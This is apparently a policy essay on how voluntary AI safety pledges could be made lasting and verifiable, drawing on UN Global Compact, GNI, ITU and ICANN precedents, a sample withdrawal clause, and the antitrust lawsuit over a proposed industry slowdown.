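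*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a technology race between two firms. Each chooses how fast to develop its technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and the leader holds back. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, so a firm with the same technology might race or wait depending on what it expects its competitor to do. No single cost of leaving a voluntary commitment would suit both situations.

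Restraint can last in this model without a government, partly because each firm knows that breaking it could restart the race. But it is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems until release, because the longer a competitor takes to find out, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating. Unlike the two firms in the model, real developers can influence how fast safety research advances, and there are more than two of them.

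## Ways to make participation last

Summit and forum organisers can rarely put a company at a disadvantage for not joining, but they do control a pledge's wording, who monitors it and what a company must do before leaving. Measures of this kind are easy to adopt, but few AI pledges include them. Stronger measures back a promise with money or law, which gives companies more reason to refuse to sign.

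### Promises that someone can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend aiming each commitment at particular companies or at one layer of the AI supply chain, such as the firms that train models. The 2023 White House commitment on model weights did neither. The 2024 White House commitments to combat image-based sexual abuse already follow some of this advice.

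An improved commitment on protecting model weights might read: "By 31 March 2027, each signatory that trains frontier models will have an outside security firm test who can copy the weights of its unreleased models, and will publish the firm's name and overall finding." This hypothetical wording specifies who must act and by when, so anyone could check on 1 April whether a company had published. The published information would reveal very little to a thief.

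Precise wording is easy to write, but a company that might miss a deadline has a reason not to sign. The six companies in the White House accord accepted dated steps in December 2026, so precision alone does not seem to deter large developers. However, they had signed a looser text first, and none of the steps requires them to delay a model. Companies can also dispute what a precise commitment covers. xAI's framework contained a numerical limit on lying, but the company claimed that its coding model was exempt.

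### A secretariat between summits

A small secretariat could keep track of summit pledges when the host changes. It could maintain one register of them, ask signatories for evidence when it is due, and give each new host a list of signatories that are late. The OECD does part of this for the G7 code, although it has been lenient about late reports.

A longer-lived example is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics run together. Its members promise to protect free expression and privacy, particularly when governments demand censorship or user data. Under its *Governance Charter*, GNI employs its own staff, its board meets at least three times a year, and member companies pay annual dues. Aung (2025) reports in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that GNI grew from 22 members in 2008 to more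 than 100.

Companies that fund an organization also gain influence over it. Companies can hold six of the 13 board seats, and expelling a member takes two-thirds of the full board and at least half of each group. At least three company representatives would therefore have to vote to expel another company. That probably reassures companies thinking of joining, but it would also make a large member very hard to expel. Governments could pay for a secretariat for AI pledges instead, but then a single government could end it by withdrawing its money.

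A secretariat adds only paperwork, so it does little to deter companies from joining, but it also gives them little reason to stay.

### Notice and reasons

The UN Global Compact, a responsible business scheme, lets a company leave at any time. According to its *Business application handbook*, an authorised representative must give written notice and explain the reasons. The Compact's website then lists the company as delisted and shows why. If the company left because it could not uphold the scheme's principles, the Compact generally recommends waiting at least three years before reapplying. The ITU requires six months' notice but no reasons.

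An AI pledge could require both. It would also have to cover rewriting, because a company that can weaken its own safety framework has no need to leave. The following clause is an illustration and comes from no existing pledge:

> A signatory may leave by giving the secretariat six months' written notice, signed by its chief executive and stating its reasons. The secretariat publishes the notice within five working days. After leaving, the company must continue to apply these commitments to every model it released before the notice expired. The secretariat keeps it on the public list, with the date and reasons for its departure, and it may rejoin after two years if it explains what has changed. A signatory that intends to weaken a commitment in its safety framework must publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons 90 days before the change takes effect. If waiting would increase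 a severe risk, it may act at once and publish within seven days. If anyone disputes whether a change weakens a commitment, an independent assessor decides and publishes the answer. Each signatory decides alone whether to leave or amend its framework, and does not discuss that decision with its competitors beforehand.

Most of the parts have precedents. The notice period comes from the ITU, the published reasons from the Global Compact and the two-year wait from GNI, which applies it to expelled members. In the ITU template that Bogdan-Martin sent to fee-exempt organisations, applicants also agree in advance that the Secretary-General may delete them from the list once they have formally ended their participation. For an AI pledge, a permanent entry marked "left" seems better than deletion, because readers could otherwise forget that the company had signed.

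Under the third paragraph, Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by 26 November 2025 for it to take effect on 24 February 2026. Critics would have had three months to object while the old promise still applied, though Anthropic could have gone ahead anyway. The weakest part of the clause is the exception for severe risks, which a company could abuse.

### Yearly reports and removal

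Companies that join the UN Global Compact promise to build ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption into their work, and to publish a report every year. The Compact's *Integrity Measures Note* sets a reporting window from 1 April to 31 July. The Compact lists a company that misses this window as "non-communicating" on its website, and delists it if it has not filed by 31 December. The handbook for applicants describes a longer grace period of another year.

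The UN Global Compact adopted its reporting rules in 2004 but first removed participants in January 2008, when it delisted 394 companies at once, according to CSRwire. Its *Delisted Participants* page showed a running total of 19,165 in May 2025, and the Compact's count had reached 20,671 by June 2026. That is an increase of about 1,500 in 13 months, in a scheme with more than 20,000 business participants and 3,800 others. The total includes non-business members, and not every delisting was a punishment, because the Compact also uses the label for companies that withdrew, merged or closed.

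A delisted company can no longer use the Compact's name or logo, loses its formal ties with the scheme and may forfeit money it has paid. To return, it must submit a valid report and a letter from its chief executive explaining what went wrong and what has changed. These consequences are modest but clear, and they follow automatically from a missed deadline, so no one has to judge the company's conduct.

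The threat of removal from the UN Global Compact has limited effect because the Compact, by its own account, has no mandate to monitor compliance. It can delist a company for egregious abuse of its principles, but only as a last resort, after the company has admitted the abuse or a court has found it guilty. It can also remove a company that refuses to answer a third party's complaint. A company that files its reports on time and replies to complaints can therefore stay listed while doing little to uphold the principles. An AI commitment with the same rules would have an up-to-date list of signatories but wouldn't show whether their models were safe.

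### Assessment by outsiders

Every two or three years, an outside assessor reviews the policies and procedures of each company in the Global Network Initiative (GNI), then examines specific cases, such as how the company handled a government's demand for user data. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, the assessor must hold GNI accreditation and may not work for the company for 12 months afterwards. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before other members see the report. GNI's accountability committee makes an initial finding, and the board decides whether the company is trying in good faith to carry out its commitments and is improving.

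If the answer is no, the board can require corrective steps, place the company under special review and eventually expel it. The charter requires notice and a chance to correct the problem first.

In the 2021/22 cycle, assessors reviewed 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) reports 114 interviews and 88 cases, or eight per company. The board found that all 11 were making good-faith efforts and gave each recommendations.

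| | UN Global Compact | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| What the company provides | A yearly report | Documents, interviews and case files every two or three years |
| Who judges it | No one judges the company's conduct routinely | An accredited assessor, a committee and the board |
| Usual result | Delisting if the report does not arrive | All 11 companies passed in 2021/22 |
| Wait before rejoining | None set for a missed report | Two years after expulsion |
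| Size | More than 20,000 businesses | 15 companies due for assessment in the 2024/25 cycle |

A pass rate of 100 per cent could mean that the members behave well or that the standard is easy to meet. Outsiders cannot tell which, because much of the evidence is confidential and GNI anonymises most of the cases it publishes. The company also chooses its assessor from the accredited list and negotiates the fee. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights resigned from GNI in 2016. In a statement reproduced in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, the Center called for "a credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies and said it saw too little interest in one among the board and members.

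There is good reason for confidentiality here. A telephone company is unlikely to describe a secret surveillance order if the report will appear online, and an AI developer has similar reasons not to publish how someone could steal its weights. An AI version could keep the evidence private and publish more of the conclusions, such as a separate finding on each commitment.

### What leaving cost Vodafone

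Vodafone passed its GNI assessment in 2022 and then left the initiative. The company says on its page *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* that it wanted to focus on its broader human rights risks and on governance at group level. Its African business, Vodacom, applied to become a GNI observer, a status that does not involve independent assessment.

In Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies*, an index of how operators treat users' rights, Vodafone fell from second place in the 2022 edition to fifth in 2026, and its score fell from 41 to 39 per cent. The index attributes some of this to the departure, after which Vodafone was less open about how it assesses the risks in government laws and demands. Vodafone also stopped explaining the legal basis on which it may comply with censorship demands.

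The two-point loss is small, and part of it is automatic because the index gives credit for belonging to an oversight body like GNI. Other changes, such as the disappearance of Vodafone's advertising rules, may be unrelated to its exit. No customer or regulator appears to have punished Vodafone for leaving. Still, the case shows that leaving can have a visible consequence when an independent group keeps scoring the company afterwards.

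### Deposits and purchasing conditions

A company could pay a deposit when it signs a pledge and lose the money if it breaks the pledge. None of the eight cases works this way. The closest precedent is the Global Compact's right to keep a delisted company's contributions, though these were fees rather than deposits.

A deposit would have to be large. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, about the rate Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, and would lose a tenth of its revenue during a six-week delay in releasing a model. The delay would cost about $230 million. A company that cared only about money would forfeit any smaller deposit and release the model.

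Such a deposit would also deter companies from joining, for the reason given in the exit-cost example, unless staying outside made them lose something too. An independent party would have to decide whether a company had breached its commitments. The forfeited money should probably not go to the forum, because the forum would then profit from every breach it found. The advantage of a deposit over a penalty for leaving is that a company can also lose it by staying and ignoring the rules.

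Governments and other large buyers could instead refuse to buy from companies that have not signed a pledge or have broken it. The UN already links purchasing to membership of the Global Compact, but mainly by making membership depend on a company's standing as a supplier. The Compact rejects applicants that the UN has barred as suppliers for ethical reasons, and it may delist a participant that the UN suspends or removes from its vendor list. Its rules do not list loss of UN contracts as a penalty for a company that merely stops reporting.

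A buyer can also use its purchasing power to press a company to drop a commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports that the government asked Anthropic to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and cancelled its contract when the company refused. OpenAI took up the contract. The Department of War then threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Purchasing conditions hold companies to their commitments only while the buyer wants them to, and in this case Anthropic lost business to a competitor because it kept its limits.

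### Contracts and statutes

Contract terms, as at ICANN, and lighter legal duties for participants, as under the EU's AI code, have the best record of keeping companies involved, because companies that refuse them are worse off. Few AI forums can offer either, so this approach usually requires a government's help.

A legislature can also require companies to follow whatever safety framework they publish, as California does in SB 53. This quickly makes a voluntary text binding without technical rules, but companies can respond by publishing less. Gallagher identifies three gaps in the current laws: weak minimum standards, no independent verification, and nothing to stop companies from weakening a commitment that becomes inconvenient. A law could fill the last gap with a notice period like the one in the sample clause, but filling the first would require someone to write a standard.

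In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two researchers whom Gallagher cites, argued that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, though it emphasized competitors more than investors when explaining the decision.

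### When a broken promise deceives customers

The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Breaking a voluntary commitment is only evidence of the legal wrong, which is misleading people about what the company does.

The commission's 2011 complaint against Google over Buzz, a social network built into Gmail, is a useful precedent because a voluntary promise led to binding obligations. Google had publicly claimed to follow the US-EU Safe Harbor privacy principles, which were voluntary, and the commission alleged that it had not. Google settled and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years.

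Customers have also sued Anthropic over its advertising of how much use its most expensive Claude plans offered. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California allowed part of the proposed class action to continue. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes the ruling as calling the advertising "plausibly misleading". The court has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone. Usage limits are easier to sue over than safety, because a subscriber can say what they paid for and what they received.

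A deception claim over a safety pledge would depend largely on the pledge's wording and on when the company changed it. "We follow our published framework" could be proven false because it describes what the company does now, while "We aim to develop AI responsibly" is almost impossible to disprove. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it has probably avoided deceiving later customers, though it may still owe something to people who relied on the old one. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the promise mattered to buyers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have never heard of the Seoul commitments.

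This kind of enforcement needs no new statute and gives signatories a reason to describe their conduct accurately. But it also encourages their lawyers to write "aim" instead of "will", which goes against the drafting advice of Wang and colleagues.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company might accept a burdensome promise if its competitors had to accept it too. Under a conditional pledge, for example, each signatory could agree to delay models above a certain risk threshold once every other frontier developer has made the same promise. Until then the pledge binds no one, so a company gives up little by signing early. Some treaties work similarly, taking effect only after a set number of ratifications.

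This addresses the pressure that companies complain about. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) mentions a July 2026 statement in which senior staff from several AI laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic's current policy already contains one such promise.

A conditional pledge is easy to sign but may never take effect, because one developer can block it by refusing. A company can sign for the good publicity while expecting another to refuse. Lowering the condition to, for example, four of the five leading developers would remove the veto but leave the fifth free to gain customers during a delay. Each company would also need to know whether the others were keeping their word, which would again require outside assessment.

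### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, even if they mean well. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in California.

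The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

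Amodei had seen the difficulty and asked the government in the essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs now cite that request as proof that the companies knew the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. No court had certified a class by early October, so the plaintiffs' theory remains largely untested (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

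The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or a regulator for rules. They argue that it is unlawful for rivals to bind one another to delay. The conditional promise is the option most exposed to antitrust law, because each company's signature is an offer that the others accept. Joint promises to publish frameworks, hire auditors or report incidents should be much safer, since they do not directly limit what anyone sells.

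The waiver has found little support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests.

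The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One recalled industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned against asking agencies to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for a ban on competitive bidding. The Chamber published the answers without names or exact numbers, so they show a range of expert opinion but not exactly how many specialists held each view.

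Guidance is easier to correct than a statute. However, a business review letter states only the department's intentions and would not have prevented private subscribers from suing. A letter is probably enough for companies that only want to share safety findings, but complete protection requires an act of Congress. The sixth paragraph of the sample clause reflects the same concern and would reduce the risk without removing it.

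### Does compulsion drive companies away?

Critics of stricter rules predict that companies will leave or never join, and that a rule written early will lock in a weak standard.

The Global Compact provides some evidence on the first. Its removals rose sharply from one half-year to a later one, according to figures in UN Global Compact (2013) and Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*.

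| | Removed for not reporting | Share of reports due | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2013 | 99 | 3% | 646 |
| July to December 2014 | 372 | 10% | 729 |

The number of new members grew by 13 per cent even though removals nearly quadrupled. Two half-years are too little data to show a trend, and recruitment campaigns may have brought in members who would otherwise have stayed away. But if the threat of removal had frightened many companies, fewer would probably have joined. They may have considered a yearly report a light burden.

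GNI asks for much more and has stayed much smaller. It assessed three companies in its first cycle in 2013/14, 11 in 2018/19 and 11 in 2021/22, and 15 were due for assessment in the latest cycle. Some members dropped out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists Millicom and Telefónica among the companies assessed in 2018/19, but neither was assessed in the next cycle. BT and Vodafone are missing from the latest list, though six new companies more than replaced them. Outside assessment has therefore not emptied the scheme, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 15.

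The European cases fit the same pattern. Most large companies signed the codes backed by law, but X and Meta stayed out. Compulsion drives some companies away, often the ones whose conduct worries people most.

The second prediction has better evidence, but "freezing" is not quite accurate, because California's law fixed only a low minimum. Companies remained free to strengthen or weaken any commitments above it, as Anthropic's separate compliance document showed. Gallagher expects rules that companies write for themselves to "converge on the weakest rules".

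Organisations with permanent staff have been able to tighten their rules after companies joined. In 2008 a company could miss two consecutive deadlines and then spend a year as "inactive" before the Global Compact removed it. Now the Global Compact gives a company five months after one missed window before removing it. GNI opened its assessments to more of its members after a strategic review. ICANN's contracts are harder to change, which prevents operators from weakening their promises but probably slows improvements too.

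To fix weak rules, Gallagher would have someone other than the companies write them. In American accounting, a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors apply to companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a related system for AI, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how companies should achieve them. These bodies could revise technical standards faster than a legislature could, but the government would have to supervise them because companies might choose the most lenient one.
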